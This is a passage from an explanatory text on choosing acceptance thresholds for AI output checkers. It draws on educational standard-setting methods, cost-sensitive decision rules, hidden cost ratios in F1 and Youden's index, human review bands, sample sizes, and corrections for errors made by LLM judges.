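Prejudice may not be the only reason people tolerate fewer errors from AI than from humans. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, most participants forgave a radiologist's missed cancer more readily than an AI's because they expect humans to make mistakes. Two participants gave a better reason, which is that a radiologist who misses a few cancers in a day does limited damage, while an AI can repeat the same mistake everywhere it is used. A grounding checker that overlooks altered figures can likewise repeat that mistake everywhere it is used.

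The double standard isn't universal, however. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with this eye condition ranked combinations of features. They cared most about the error rate and whether anyone checked the result, and little about whether a human or an AI made the decision. People may express different priorities when they rank combinations than when they are asked directly about machines, so an organisation that consults its users should be wary of relying on one style of question.

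### Naming a tolerable rate

An organisation can also declare a limit, for example that at most 1% of released answers may contain an unsupported claim. The rule is easy to state and check, but it is harder to justify choosing 1% over 3%. Glass called this way of setting standards "counting backwards from 100%". An author starts from perfection and subtracts something for human error, which comes to 5% for one author and 20% for another. The educationist Ralph Tyler put mastery of early reading at 85% and explained the missing 15% as an allowance for lapses.

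A round-number cut-off can stay in use for a long time once it is adopted. South Korea's medical licensing exam has a fixed pass mark of 60%, which *Possibility of independent use of the yes/no Angoff and Hofstee methods* describes as an arbitrary convention. Many AI evaluation papers follow a convention too, judging the agreement between a model and human raters by the Landis–Koch scale, which calls a value above 0.61 "substantial". *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) objects that the scale was made for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority in AI evaluation. For a related measure of agreement, the paper proposes minimum values that are also round numbers but rise with the stakes, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed.

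A tolerable error rate is easier to judge as a number of people affected. If a bank's AI system gives 10,000 answers a day, a 1% error rate means 100 of them contain an unsupported claim, and the bank can ask what the customers who receive them stand to lose.

### Panels that judge examples

Schools and licensing bodies have long used panels to choose a cut score, the mark a candidate needs to pass, in a procedure they call standard setting. Much of it depends on the borderline candidate, who is neither clearly good enough nor clearly not. Zieky and Perie report that research favours panels of 10 to 15 judges.

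In the Angoff method, judges estimate how many of 100 borderline candidates would answer each exam question correctly. If a judge's estimates for a four-question test are 90, 70, 60 and 40, a borderline candidate should get 2.6 questions right on average, so this judge's cut score is 65%. The judges discuss their widest disagreements and may revise their estimates, and the organisers then average the results.

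The bookmark method needs data from real candidates, which the organisers use to arrange the questions in a booklet from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through the booklet and places a bookmark before the first question that a borderline candidate would have less than about a two-in-three chance of answering correctly. A statistical model converts the position of each bookmark into a score, and the panel usually takes the median of these scores.

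The other two methods start from real candidates or their work. In the borderline group method, judges identify the candidates they consider borderline, and the median score of that group becomes the cut score. In the contrasting groups method, judges sort candidates into adequate and inadequate without seeing their scores. The organisers then calculate the percentage of candidates at each score who were judged adequate, and smooth these percentages because they can be erratic when few candidates have the same score. They set the cut score where the percentage reaches 50%, or higher if passing an inadequate candidate is worse than failing an adequate one.

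The Angoff and bookmark methods rely on an exam with a list of questions, so they have no direct equivalent for a grounding score. A chatbot's answer is more like an essay, which judges can read and discuss. Zieky and Perie recommend the contrasting groups method for that kind of work, and note that it is the only standard-setting method that also estimates both error rates. They suggest at least 100 cases in each group, so if 5% of answers are bad, a panel would have to read about 2,000 random answers to find 100 bad ones. Choosing answers evenly across the range of scores should reduce the work.

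The borderline group method needs only the scores of answers that reviewers call borderline, and it sets the threshold at their median. Suppose a bank's reviewers read a batch of chatbot answers without seeing the scores and call five of them borderline. If the checker scored these five 0.58, 0.63, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.79, the threshold would be 0.66, and three of the five would pass.

Using the median keeps one extreme score from shifting the threshold much. If the highest score had been 0.95 instead of 0.79, the median would still be 0.66, while the mean would have risen from 0.67 to 0.71. But five answers are too few for a stable threshold. If the reviewers decide that the answer scoring 0.58 isn't borderline after all, the median rises to 0.685. If they drop the one scoring 0.79 instead, it falls to 0.645.

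When borderline cases have widely different scores, Zieky and Perie suspect that the judges hold different standards or are judging something the test doesn't measure. For example, the bank's reviewers might have called an answer borderline because it was rude or confusing, which a grounding score doesn't measure.

### Is every cut score arbitrary?

Glass thought the whole enterprise misguided. He published his argument in a journal in 1978, and it started a dispute that specialists still cite.

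He held that skill increases continuously, with no point at which incompetence ends. Some successful parents, for example, will fall below any minimum reading level set for parents. A percentage score also has no fixed meaning. Two questions on an American reading test measured the same narrow skill, recognising words spelled with "ir", but 56% of second-graders got "firm" right and 88% got "girl" right. A pass mark of eight out of ten would be harsh on a test made up of questions like "firm" and lenient on one made up of questions like "girl". He thought that weighing the two kinds of error against each other doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide how bad each error is.

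Glass's most striking evidence came from a 1976 experiment by Andrews and Hecht, in which eight judges used two methods to set a pass mark for the same professional exam. Ebel's method, in which judges sort the questions by difficulty and relevance and then estimate how a borderline candidate would do, gave a pass mark of 69%. Nedelsky's method, in which judges decide which wrong options a borderline candidate could rule out, gave 46%. Glass estimated, on rough assumptions, that 7% of candidates would pass at the 69% mark and 63% at the 46% mark.

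James Popham and Ronald Hambleton, specialists in educational testing, replied in 1978 that a standard can rest on judgement without being capricious. A panel that knows the subject and considers the consequences of its decision isn't acting on a whim. According to the blog post *Cut scores and democracy*, Popham and the philosopher Michael Scriven also argued that even an arbitrary cut score may be justified if it helps to improve education.

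*Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods 1* (2025), a training text, describes the debate as short and intense and says it left the field without an agreed theory. More and more specialists stopped treating a cut score as an estimate of a true value, which concedes part of Glass's case. Popham and Hambleton were right that reasons can make one standard better than another, but how far reasons narrow the choice is still disputed. If the same judges can defend both 46% and 69%, good reasoning leaves a wide range, and the panel should look at who would pass and fail before it sets the cut score.

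Glass preferred to judge whether results were getting better or worse. He described a Florida school district that replaced its definition of intellectual disability all at once in 1975. So many pupils moved into regular classes that the district went back to the old definition after a chaotic first month. Glass would have moved the cut-off slightly and watched what happened. He admitted that this only postpones the problem, because someone must still decide how large a decline is tolerable. An automatic release system still needs a cut-off, since it has to release or withhold each answer. But a team that raises its threshold from 0.66 to 0.68 can apply his caution by reading the newly blocked answers before going further.

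### Same exam, different cut scores

Later studies have confirmed that the method matters. In *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards*, Tappan, Freeland and colleagues (2025) set cut scores for a practical test of physical therapy students and applied them to 92 earlier students' results. In *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018) had the same six professors apply four methods to a 250-question exam.

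| Exam | Method | Cut score | Candidates who would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical therapy | Angoff | 67.8% | 98.9% |
| Physical therapy | contrasting groups | 83.3% | 71.7% |
| Physical therapy | borderline group | 86.1% | 60.9% |
| Radiological technology | Angoff | 71.3% | 63.0% |
| Radiological technology | bookmark | 64.5% | 77.4% |
| Radiological technology | Ebel | 62.2% | 79.7% |
| Radiological technology | Hofstee | 62.0% | 79.7% |

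The Angoff method gave the lowest cut score on one exam and the highest on the other, so it isn't predictably strict or lenient. In the Korean study, switching from Angoff to Ebel would have changed the outcome for 438 of 2,622 candidates.

Some of the gap in the physical therapy study may come from using different judges, since nine people made the Angoff estimates and ten others rated the students they had watched. Burr, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Standard setting anchor statements*, used a design that can separate the effect of the judges from the effect of the method. Two panels, of seven and eight judges, each used two methods to set standards for the same two tests. In one method, judges rate how important it is to know the material rather than estimate how many borderline candidates would know it. Rating importance suits AI outputs, because an error in a dose matters however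 hard the dose was to get right.

The differences between methods' cut scores aren't always large. In *Establishing a minimum passing score for the rating scale in simulation training*, three methods gave cut scores between 63.4% and 70.6%. In *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education*, the methods agreed for senior doctors in training but differed significantly for junior ones. *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* quotes the testing theorist Robert Brennan, who saw little reason to expect different methods to converge.

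A disagreement between methods can also reveal a fault in the score. Tappan and colleagues found that a student's result on 14 safety items predicted whether the assessors would rate the performance a pass, but the total score had no statistically significant effect. They came to favour separate cut scores of 85.0% for the safety items and 66.1% for the rest. A hospital that applies a separate rule to doses and allergies follows the same reasoning.

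The Hofstee method helps prevent standards that nobody would accept in practice. Judges state the highest and lowest cut scores they could accept, and the highest and lowest failure rates. In the Korean study, the acceptable cut scores ran from 52.83 to 70, but the same professors' Angoff result was 71.27, above their stated maximum. Before calculating a threshold, a company could likewise ask its panel members what share of good answers they would be willing to see blocked.

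### Borrowed pass marks

Published examples of a full standard-setting panel for AI outputs are hard to find. Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly borrow a pass mark or a statistic from educational testing.

*Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?* (2025) compares language models' scores with the pass marks of professional certification exams, and treats a model that reaches the mark as comparable to a minimally qualified candidate. Using an existing pass mark avoids convening a panel to set one, but exam boards choose their pass marks for human candidates. A person who can answer questions about site safety can usually do related things that the exam doesn't test, while a model with the same mark may not be able to.

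A borrowed pass mark can also fail because the model marks on a different scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applied a pass mark of 600 points to essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school exam. With the most severe of the cheap model judges, 56% of all essays failed although their reference marks were high enough to pass. Correcting the model's severity with 100 essays of known marks reduced this share to 10%, but another 16% now passed when they should have failed, so the model still put 26% of the essays on the wrong side. A panel that sets a threshold therefore needs scores from the checker that will apply it. The statistics that testers use to estimate how consistently a pass mark sorts candidates may not reveal the problem, and *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns against taking them at face value for model judges.

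### Who sits on the panel?

Staff can change an acceptance standard without changing the threshold. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes automated checks on an educational AI product. After a data scientist and two senior engineers reviewed the checks, the team softened the instructions to the model judges. A response now passes if the violation is a judgement call, and a single local fault isn't enough to fail it. The team kept a set of severe cases to test whether the softened checks still caught them. These rules may be sensible for reducing false alarms, but a teacher might well object that a good explanation with one wrong formula could pass, because the formula is a single local fault.

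Zieky and Perie want judges who know the subject, represent the groups concerned, and have no personal incentive to be strict or lenient. A company's own staff may not meet the last condition, because the company pays for someone to take the call when a chatbot withholds an answer, while the customer may have to pay a fee when the answer is wrong. Customers also have their own interests. They don't pay for the call centre, but they lose time when the chatbot withholds a good answer.

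One solution is to divide the work. A pharmacist can judge whether a record supports a stated dose, and patients can say which mistakes they would accept. In educational testing, policymakers may adjust the panel's cut-off before it takes effect. If the company that runs the chatbot has the same power, it can overrule everyone else, so the affected groups need some say over the final cut-off.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies a procedure for finding a proposal that every stakeholder accepts. Each stakeholder has a minimum requirement and answers only yes or no to concrete proposals. A proposal can be a mixture that sends some prompts to one version of a system and the rest to another, such as the strict and lenient chatbots discussed earlier. If a safety officer accepts harmful replies to at most 0.5% of risky prompts, at least 62.5% of prompts must go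 to the strict version. If the users' representative accepts refusals of at most 9% of harmless requests, at most 70% of prompts can go to the strict version, so any share from 62.5% to 70% satisfies both. If the representative insists on 8%, the upper limit drops to 60% and no mixture satisfies both.

*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* points out that keeping the old version doesn't solve the developer's problem, because somebody has rejected that option too. The paper therefore looks for mixtures of options with minimal violations of the stakeholders' requirements. If that means counting violations, a patient's risk of an overdose counts no more than a department's loss of an hour a week, unless someone decides to give the patient more weight.

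## How is the threshold found from labelled examples?

To turn an acceptance standard into a threshold, a team collects outputs from real use and has people label each one good or bad without seeing its score. The team then calculates the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate at each candidate threshold and picks the one whose balance of errors it finds most acceptable. It measures both rates again on labelled outputs it didn't use to choose the threshold.

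### Collecting the labels

The labelled outputs should come from the system that the threshold will control, because a checker's error rates vary widely between kinds of text. A bank that tests its chatbot on questions written by its own staff will see few of the misspelt, half-finished questions that customers type.

Labellers shouldn't see the scores, because someone who knows that the checker scored an answer 0.95 may look less carefully for errors. The checker would then appear more accurate than it is.

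A team that labels extra low-scoring outputs to find more bad ones has to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a week, and 8,000 of them pass a threshold of 0.7. People label 200 answers that passed and 200 that failed, and find 5 bad answers in the first group and 80 in the second. Each labelled answer represents 40 answers in the first group but only 10 in the second, so the week's answers included about 200 bad ones that passed and 800 that failed. The false acceptance rate is therefore about 20%. Without the correction it would appear to be 6%, because 5 of the 85 bad answers in the sample passed.

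### Three thresholds for one checker

The table shows an invented case in which people labelled 1,000 answers and found 100 bad ones. The checker's score isn't calibrated. To compare thresholds, let *A* be the penalty for accepting a bad answer and *R* the penalty for rejecting a good one. A threshold's total penalty is *A* times the number of bad answers accepted plus *R* times the number of good answers rejected. The last three columns give this total with *R* set to 1.

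| Threshold | Bad accepted | Good rejected | False acceptance | False rejection | Cost if *A*/*R* = 2 | Cost if *A*/*R* = 10 | Cost if *A*/*R* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 45 | 40% | 5% | **125** | 445 | 1,245 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 135 | 20% | 15% | 175 | **335** | 735 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 400 | 8% | 44% | 416 | 480 | **640** |

The threshold that does the least total harm is 0.5 for a team that considers a bad answer twice as harmful as a withheld good one, 0.7 if the ratio is 10, and 0.9 if it is 30. A panel or a manager has to supply this ratio, *A*/*R*, but a rough estimate is usually enough. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 stops 20 bad answers and blocks 90 more good ones, so it reduces total harm if the ratio is above 4.5. Moving from 0.7 to 0.9 stops 12 more bad answers and blocks another 265 good ones, so it reduces total harm if the ratio is above about 22. Two colleagues who put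 the ratio at 6 and at 20 can therefore agree on 0.7. If the ratio is above 62.5, even 0.9 is too lenient, and withholding every answer by doing without the chatbot would do less harm.

With real data, a team would try every observed score as a threshold and plot the results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve has one point for each threshold, with the false acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and the share of good answers accepted on the vertical axis. The three thresholds in the table would lie at (40%, 95%), (20%, 85%) and (8%, 56%). A checker that scored answers at random would produce a diagonal line, because it would accept good and bad answers at the same rate.

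A risk-coverage curve shows how the same choice affects users. Coverage is the share of all outputs that the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among the accepted outputs. In the invented case, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers coverage from 89.5% to 78.5% and risk from 4.5% to 2.5%. Raising it further to 0.9 lowers coverage to 50.8% but risk only to 1.6%.

Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, tested a range of thresholds for a method that asks a language model to rate its own confidence in the facts a question requires, and lets it answer only if the average rating reaches the threshold. Eleven models answered 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, and risk from 11.5% to 11.2%. At 0.9, coverage fell to 87.6% and risk to 10.3%. Most of the average ratings were evidently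 above 0.8, so a team that had tested only 0.5 and 0.7 might have concluded that the threshold made no difference. Şenol therefore treats the threshold as a setting to tune by experiment, not as a probability.

In the same results, the method with a threshold of 0.9 gave about 42 fewer wrong answers and about 82 fewer right ones per 1,000 questions than models that reasoned step by step and had to answer every question. The method is therefore worth using if giving a wrong answer is more than about twice as bad as missing a right one.

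### When the score is a probability

With a calibrated score, the threshold follows from the costs alone. Suppose an output has probability *p* of being good. Accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, because it is bad with probability 1 − *p*. Rejecting it costs *pR* on average. Accepting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

(1 − *p*)*A* ≤ *pR*, that is, when *p* ≥ *A* / (*A* + *R*).

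If accepting a bad answer is ten times as harmful as withholding a good one, the threshold is 10/11 (about 0.91). If the two errors are equally harmful, it is 0.5. Many software tools use 0.5 by default, but *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this is probably not the best setting for a given task.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the standard account of this rule and describes a common mistake in assigning costs. A cost table published with a dataset of German loan applicants lists a cost to the bank for refusing a loan to a good customer but none for refusing one to a bad customer, even though the bank has the same amount of money after either refusal.

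A chatbot team can make the same mistake. Suppose a wrong answer costs a bank £10, and whenever the chatbot withholds an answer, good or bad, the customer phones, which costs the bank £5. Withholding a bad answer therefore saves only £5, so *A* and *R* are both £5 and the threshold is 0.5. If the team forgets the calls that follow withheld bad answers, it will set *A* at £10 and the threshold at 0.67.

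The costs can also differ from one output to the next. In Elkan's example, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, while one that approves a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in customer annoyance. Under the cost rule, the bank should approve a $100 payment only if it is at least 85% likely to be legitimate, and a $1,000 payment only if it is at least 96% likely. A chatbot could likewise use a higher threshold for questions about mortgages than for questions about opening hours.

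A proposal from OpenAI uses the same rule in reverse, starting from a threshold and deriving a cost. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. They would have each question tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* can then expect

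*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

In the terms of the cost rule, a model that withholds a right answer gives up 1 point, so *R* is 1, and *A* is *t*/(1 − *t*). Putting these into *A*/(*A* + *R*) gives *t* again. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a penalty of 9 points, so a team that picks 0.9 for a calibrated score is treating a bad answer as nine times as costly as a withheld good one, whether it meant to or not. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

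Kalai and colleagues would ideally base the penalty on real harm, but they consider this impractical for a general benchmark because the harm depends on the application and its users. A company that runs one chatbot for one group of customers is better placed to estimate it. Training a model to follow such instructions has also proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), which presents a new method for doing so, reports that an earlier attempt failed to make a model behave differently at different values of *t*. A separate checker avoids this problem because the software applies the threshold after the model has answered.

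### When more of the outputs are bad

In the invented case, 2.5% of the answers accepted at a threshold of 0.7 are bad. Suppose the bank switches to a cheaper language model, and 300 of every 1,000 answers are now bad. If the checker's two error rates stay the same, it accepts 60 bad answers and 595 good ones, so 9.2% of the accepted answers are bad.

Tripling the number of bad answers also changes the best threshold. With *A*/*R* at 10, the total costs at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are now 1,235, 705 and 551, so the team should move from 0.7 to 0.9. Each increase in the threshold now catches three times as many bad answers and blocks fewer good ones.

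With a calibrated score, the threshold stays at *A*/(*A* + *R*), but the scores need adjusting. Elkan derives the correction, which is simplest in odds. Before the switch, a score of 0.95 meant odds of 19 to 1 that the answer was good. Good answers outnumbered bad ones by 9 to 1 then and by 7 to 3 now, so the overall odds have fallen by a factor of about 3.9. Dividing 19 by 3.9 gives odds of about 4.9 to 1, or a probability of 83%. The answer used to pass the threshold of 0.91 but should now fail.

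The correction is valid only if the checker's scores for good answers have the same distribution as before, and so do its scores for bad answers. A change of language model could easily break that condition, for example if the new model's errors copy more of the source's wording, which makes them hard for checkers to detect. If the condition fails, the team needs new labels.

### The costs hidden in F1 and Youden's index

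Many studies choose the threshold that maximises a summary statistic, without stating how serious a false acceptance is relative to a false rejection. Maximising the statistic still gives the two errors a relative weight, which may be one that nobody would have chosen.

Youden's index is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators* explains that the threshold with the highest index is the point on the ROC curve with the greatest vertical distance above the diagonal. Research on checkers mostly reports balanced accuracy, which is always highest at the same threshold as Youden's index. In the invented case, the index is highest at a threshold of 0.7, where it is 0.65, compared with 0.55 at 0.5 and 0.48 at 0.9.

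Adding the two rates gives a percentage point of false acceptance the same weight as a percentage point of false rejection. With 100 bad answers and 900 good ones, a percentage point is one bad answer or nine good ones, so maximising the index treats accepting a bad answer as nine times as serious an error as withholding a good one. With 300 bad answers and 700 good ones, that ratio drops to 2.3. The index is still highest at 0.7, but a team that considers accepting a bad answer nine times as serious should move the threshold to 0.9.

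Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, made this point about medical tests. If a quarter of the people tested have the disease, maximising the index counts one missed patient as heavily as three false alarms, and if three quarters have it, the weights are reversed. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist judging a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men. Smits shows that the index weights both errors equally only when half the people tested have the disease, although it is often described as weighting them equally, for instance in *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*.

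The Parkinson's paper also describes a different cut-off, for estimating how common a condition is. This cut-off makes the share of people who fail the test equal the share who have the condition, so the two kinds of error roughly cancel out. In the invented case it would be close to 0.5, where the checker rejects 105 answers and 100 are bad. A bank could reasonably use 0.5 to estimate how many answers are bad each month and 0.7 to decide which answers to release.

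F1 is harder to interpret because it depends on which class counts as positive. It equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of positives the checker classifies correctly, *FP* the number of negatives it classifies as positive, and *FN* the number of positives it classifies as negative. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 answers are bad. With the same checker and labels, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.7 if the bad answers are the positive class, and at 0.5 if the good answers are.

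Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, showed that for a calibrated score, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. F1 is at most 1, so the cut-off is at most 0.5. Unless its checker is perfect, a team that maximises F1 with good answers as the positive class will therefore release some answers that are slightly more likely to be bad than good. That makes sense only if releasing a bad answer does less harm than withholding a good one.

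The rule is stricter when bad answers are the positive class. If the highest F1 is 0.59, the checker rejects any answer with at least a 29% chance of being bad, which implies that *A*/*R* is about 2.4. A worse checker has a lower F1 and so a higher implied ratio. Lipton and colleagues prove that if a checker can't tell good answers from bad at all, labelling every item positive maximises F1, which here means rejecting every answer.

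They also show that whether an item counts as positive can depend on the other items in its batch. An item with a 10% chance of being positive counts as positive if no other item in the batch has a higher chance. In a large batch where all the others have a 50% chance, the cut-off is about a third, so the same item counts as negative. It is hard to justify treating a customer's answer differently because of what other customers asked that day.

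These statistics are still useful for comparing checkers. Smits adds that a team doesn't need a cut-off early in a test's development, before it knows the costs or the base rate. It can instead measure the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen good output scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one.

### Two thresholds with people in between

With a single threshold, every output is either released or withheld, including those with the least certain scores. A team can instead set two thresholds, releasing outputs that score above the upper one, withholding those that score below the lower one, and sending the rest to a person. Şenol compares declining to answer with a doctor referring a patient to a specialist when there is too little evidence for a diagnosis.

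The cost rule extends to this case. Let *H* be the cost of reviewing one output, and suppose the reviewer is always right. Accepting an output costs (1 − *p*)*A* on average, rejecting it costs *pR*, and reviewing it costs *H*. Review has the lowest average cost when *p* lies between *H*/*R* and 1 − *H*/*A*. With *A* at 10, *R* at 1 and *H* at 0.2, this range runs from 0.2 to 0.98. It narrows as *H* rises and disappears when *H* reaches *AR*/(*A* + *R*), which is 0.91 here.

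For an uncalibrated score, the team can compare bands by counting errors, as it did for single thresholds. The next table uses the same 1,000 answers, 100 of them bad, with *A* at 10 and *R* at 1 as before.

| Rule | Bad released | Good withheld | Reviewed | Cost if *H* = 0.2 | Cost if *H* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| single threshold at 0.7 | 20 | 135 | 0 | 335 | 335 |
| review from 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 45 | 110 | 267 | **300** |
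| review from 0.5 to 0.9 | 8 | 45 | 387 | **202** | 319 |

Both bands beat the best single threshold. The wide band is better when *H*, the weight given to each review, is below about 0.43, and the narrow band is better above that. In the narrow band, reviewers release 90 good answers that the single threshold would have blocked. In the wide band, they also stop 12 bad answers that the single threshold would have released, but they have to read 277 more answers.

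Real reviewers make mistakes. If they let through a tenth of the bad answers in the wide band and wrongly withhold a twentieth of the good ones, the cost with *H* at 0.2 rises from 202 to about 252, still well below 335. But only about one in twelve of the answers they read would be bad, and people who find errors that rarely may start to skim. Review also takes time. A hospital can hold a discharge summary for ten minutes, but a customer waiting for a chatbot's reply may have left by then.

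### How many labels are enough?

*EverydayGPT* (Nahal, 2026) reports a test of 300 answers that found no errors in a small question-answering system that runs on an ordinary computer. Two annotators checked the answers for five kinds of error, such as unsupported claims and wrong numbers, without knowing which configuration of the system they were judging.

The system may still make such errors. If 1% of its answers contained one, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A true rate of about 1% is therefore the highest that is compatible with the audit at the usual 95% confidence level. In general, when *n* checked outputs contain no errors, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A team that wants to show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is bad needs about 3,000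 checked answers with no errors.

The rule accounts only for chance variation in the sample. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends also asking how thorough the search for harm was. Nahal acknowledges that the audit's questions came from subjects that the system's documents covered well, that other definitions of an error might give different rates, and that 300 answers are too few to detect rare errors.

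Nahal reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 for agreement between the audit's annotators, which is puzzling. Kappa compares how often two people agree with how often they would agree by chance, and if both annotators had labelled all 300 answers "no error", the formula would give zero divided by zero. Either the figure describes other labels, or the annotators marked some errors that the final count leaves out.

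When a test does find errors, the precision of the estimated false acceptance rate depends on the number of bad outputs in the sample. In the invented case, the threshold of 0.7 accepts 20 of 100 bad answers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29% for the false acceptance rate. The interval for the false rejection rate is narrower, about 13% to 17%, because that rate is estimated from 900 good answers.

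### Testing on fresh labels

A team that picks the threshold with the best results on its labelled outputs will usually see worse results afterwards. Some thresholds do well on a particular sample partly by luck, because a few bad outputs happened to score just below them. Picking the best performer favours these thresholds, and the luck doesn't carry over to new outputs.

Researchers have measured this effect in screening for depression, where a patient whose questionnaire score reaches a cut-off goes on to a full assessment. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with the records of 13,255 people who had completed another such questionnaire. The experimenters drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from these records and chose the cut-off with the highest Youden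 index in each. The chosen cut-offs ranged from 5 to 17. On average, the samples overstated by 7 percentage points the share of depressed people that the questionnaire catches. With samples of 1,000 people, the cut-offs ranged from 8 to 13 and the overstatement fell to 1 point.

Levis and colleagues repeated the exercise with 44,503 people from 100 studies of the PHQ-9 and again found that small samples gave varying cut-offs and exaggerated accuracy. They also cite a review of 172 published studies, which had a median of 194 participants, only about 20 of them depressed. About three quarters of the studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using the new cut-off. Much of the apparent difference between populations may have been due to chance. A company that finds a best threshold of 0.64 for one department and 0.73 for another, from a few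 hundred answers each, should suspect that much of that difference is due to chance too.

To avoid this optimism, the team sets aside some of its labelled outputs, chooses the threshold on the rest, and reports only the error rates on the ones it set aside. If it dislikes those rates and adjusts the threshold, it has used the test labels to make the choice and needs new ones. When labels are scarce, the team can divide them into five parts, choose a threshold on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has served as the test. The average result shows how well the procedure tends to work, but it isn't a formal bound on future errors. Getting such a bound requires computing the threshold differently.

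### When a model supplies the labels

Because human labels are expensive, many teams have a strong language model judge the outputs instead. The judge's mistakes distort the measured error rates, as human labelling mistakes do. Let *q*₁ be the share of good outputs that the judge labels good, and *q*₀ the share of bad outputs that it labels bad. Suppose *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7, and the judge labels the 1,000 answers from the invented case. It labels about 91 of the 785 answers that score at least 0.7 as bad, although only 20 are. It labels about 70 of the 215 lower-scoring answers as bad, although 80 are. The checker's false acceptance rate therefore appears to be 57% instead of 20%.

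If the team knows *q*₁ and *q*₀, it can undo the distortion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen devised for medical tests in 1978:

corrected share of good outputs = (*share labelled good* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

The judge labels 88.5% of the accepted answers good. The formula corrects this to (0.885 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 97.5%, which is the true share. With these values of *q*₁ and *q*₀, the raw labels overstate the true share of good outputs when it is below 75% and understate it when it is above 75%. Outputs that have passed a threshold are mostly good, so a judge of this kind will understate how many of them are good.

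To estimate *q*₁ and *q*₀, people have to label some of the outputs the judge has labelled, and small mistakes in these estimates can change the result a great deal. If *q*₁ were really 0.88 and the team believed it was 0.9, the formula would put the error rate among accepted answers at 5.8% when it was really 2.5%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for this uncertainty. In one of their examples, with the same *q*₁ and *q*₀, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. This may be enough to compare two mediocre models, but it is far too wide to measure an error rate of 2.5%.

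For rare errors, a judge this weak isn't worth using. According to Lee and colleagues' variance formula, people would have to label about 9,100 good answers to estimate the 2.5% to within one percentage point either way, even if the judge labelled an unlimited number. Without the judge, they would need to label only about 940 accepted answers, chosen at random.

Reusing one estimate of the judge's accuracy for several language models reduces the number of labels needed but can give a false result. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on mathematics and biology exam questions answered by two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The correction divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, the judge's Youden's index, so any error grows as the index approaches zero. In biology, one judge had an index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's, which is barely better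 than guessing. Comparing the models with a shared correction could produce a confident estimate that the better model was the worse one.

Fiedler advises measuring the judge's index separately for each model before sharing a correction between them. In simulations, another method, PPI++, performed better. PPI++ takes the average of the human labels and adjusts it according to how the judge's average differs between the human-labelled outputs and the rest. It needs human labels for every model under comparison, so it saves less labelling.

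A team setting a threshold faces a similar problem within a single model's outputs. To correct the false acceptance rate, it must apply the formula separately to the outputs above and below the threshold, and the judge may not be equally accurate on both sides. The bad outputs above the threshold are the ones the checker scored too highly, often because their wording stays close to the source. If the same wording also misleads the judge, *q*₀ will be lower there than it is overall, and the corrected rate will undercount the errors that both models missed. People therefore need to label a sample from each side of the threshold, and above all from the accepted outputs, since users will see those.

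## What can a statistical guarantee promise about accepted outputs?

Under certain conditions, a statistical guarantee limits how often a threshold will fail on future outputs, whereas a test on fresh labels only shows how often it failed on the outputs tested. Guarantees differ in which errors they limit, but all of them depend on future outputs resembling the ones that people have checked.

### If the score is a probability

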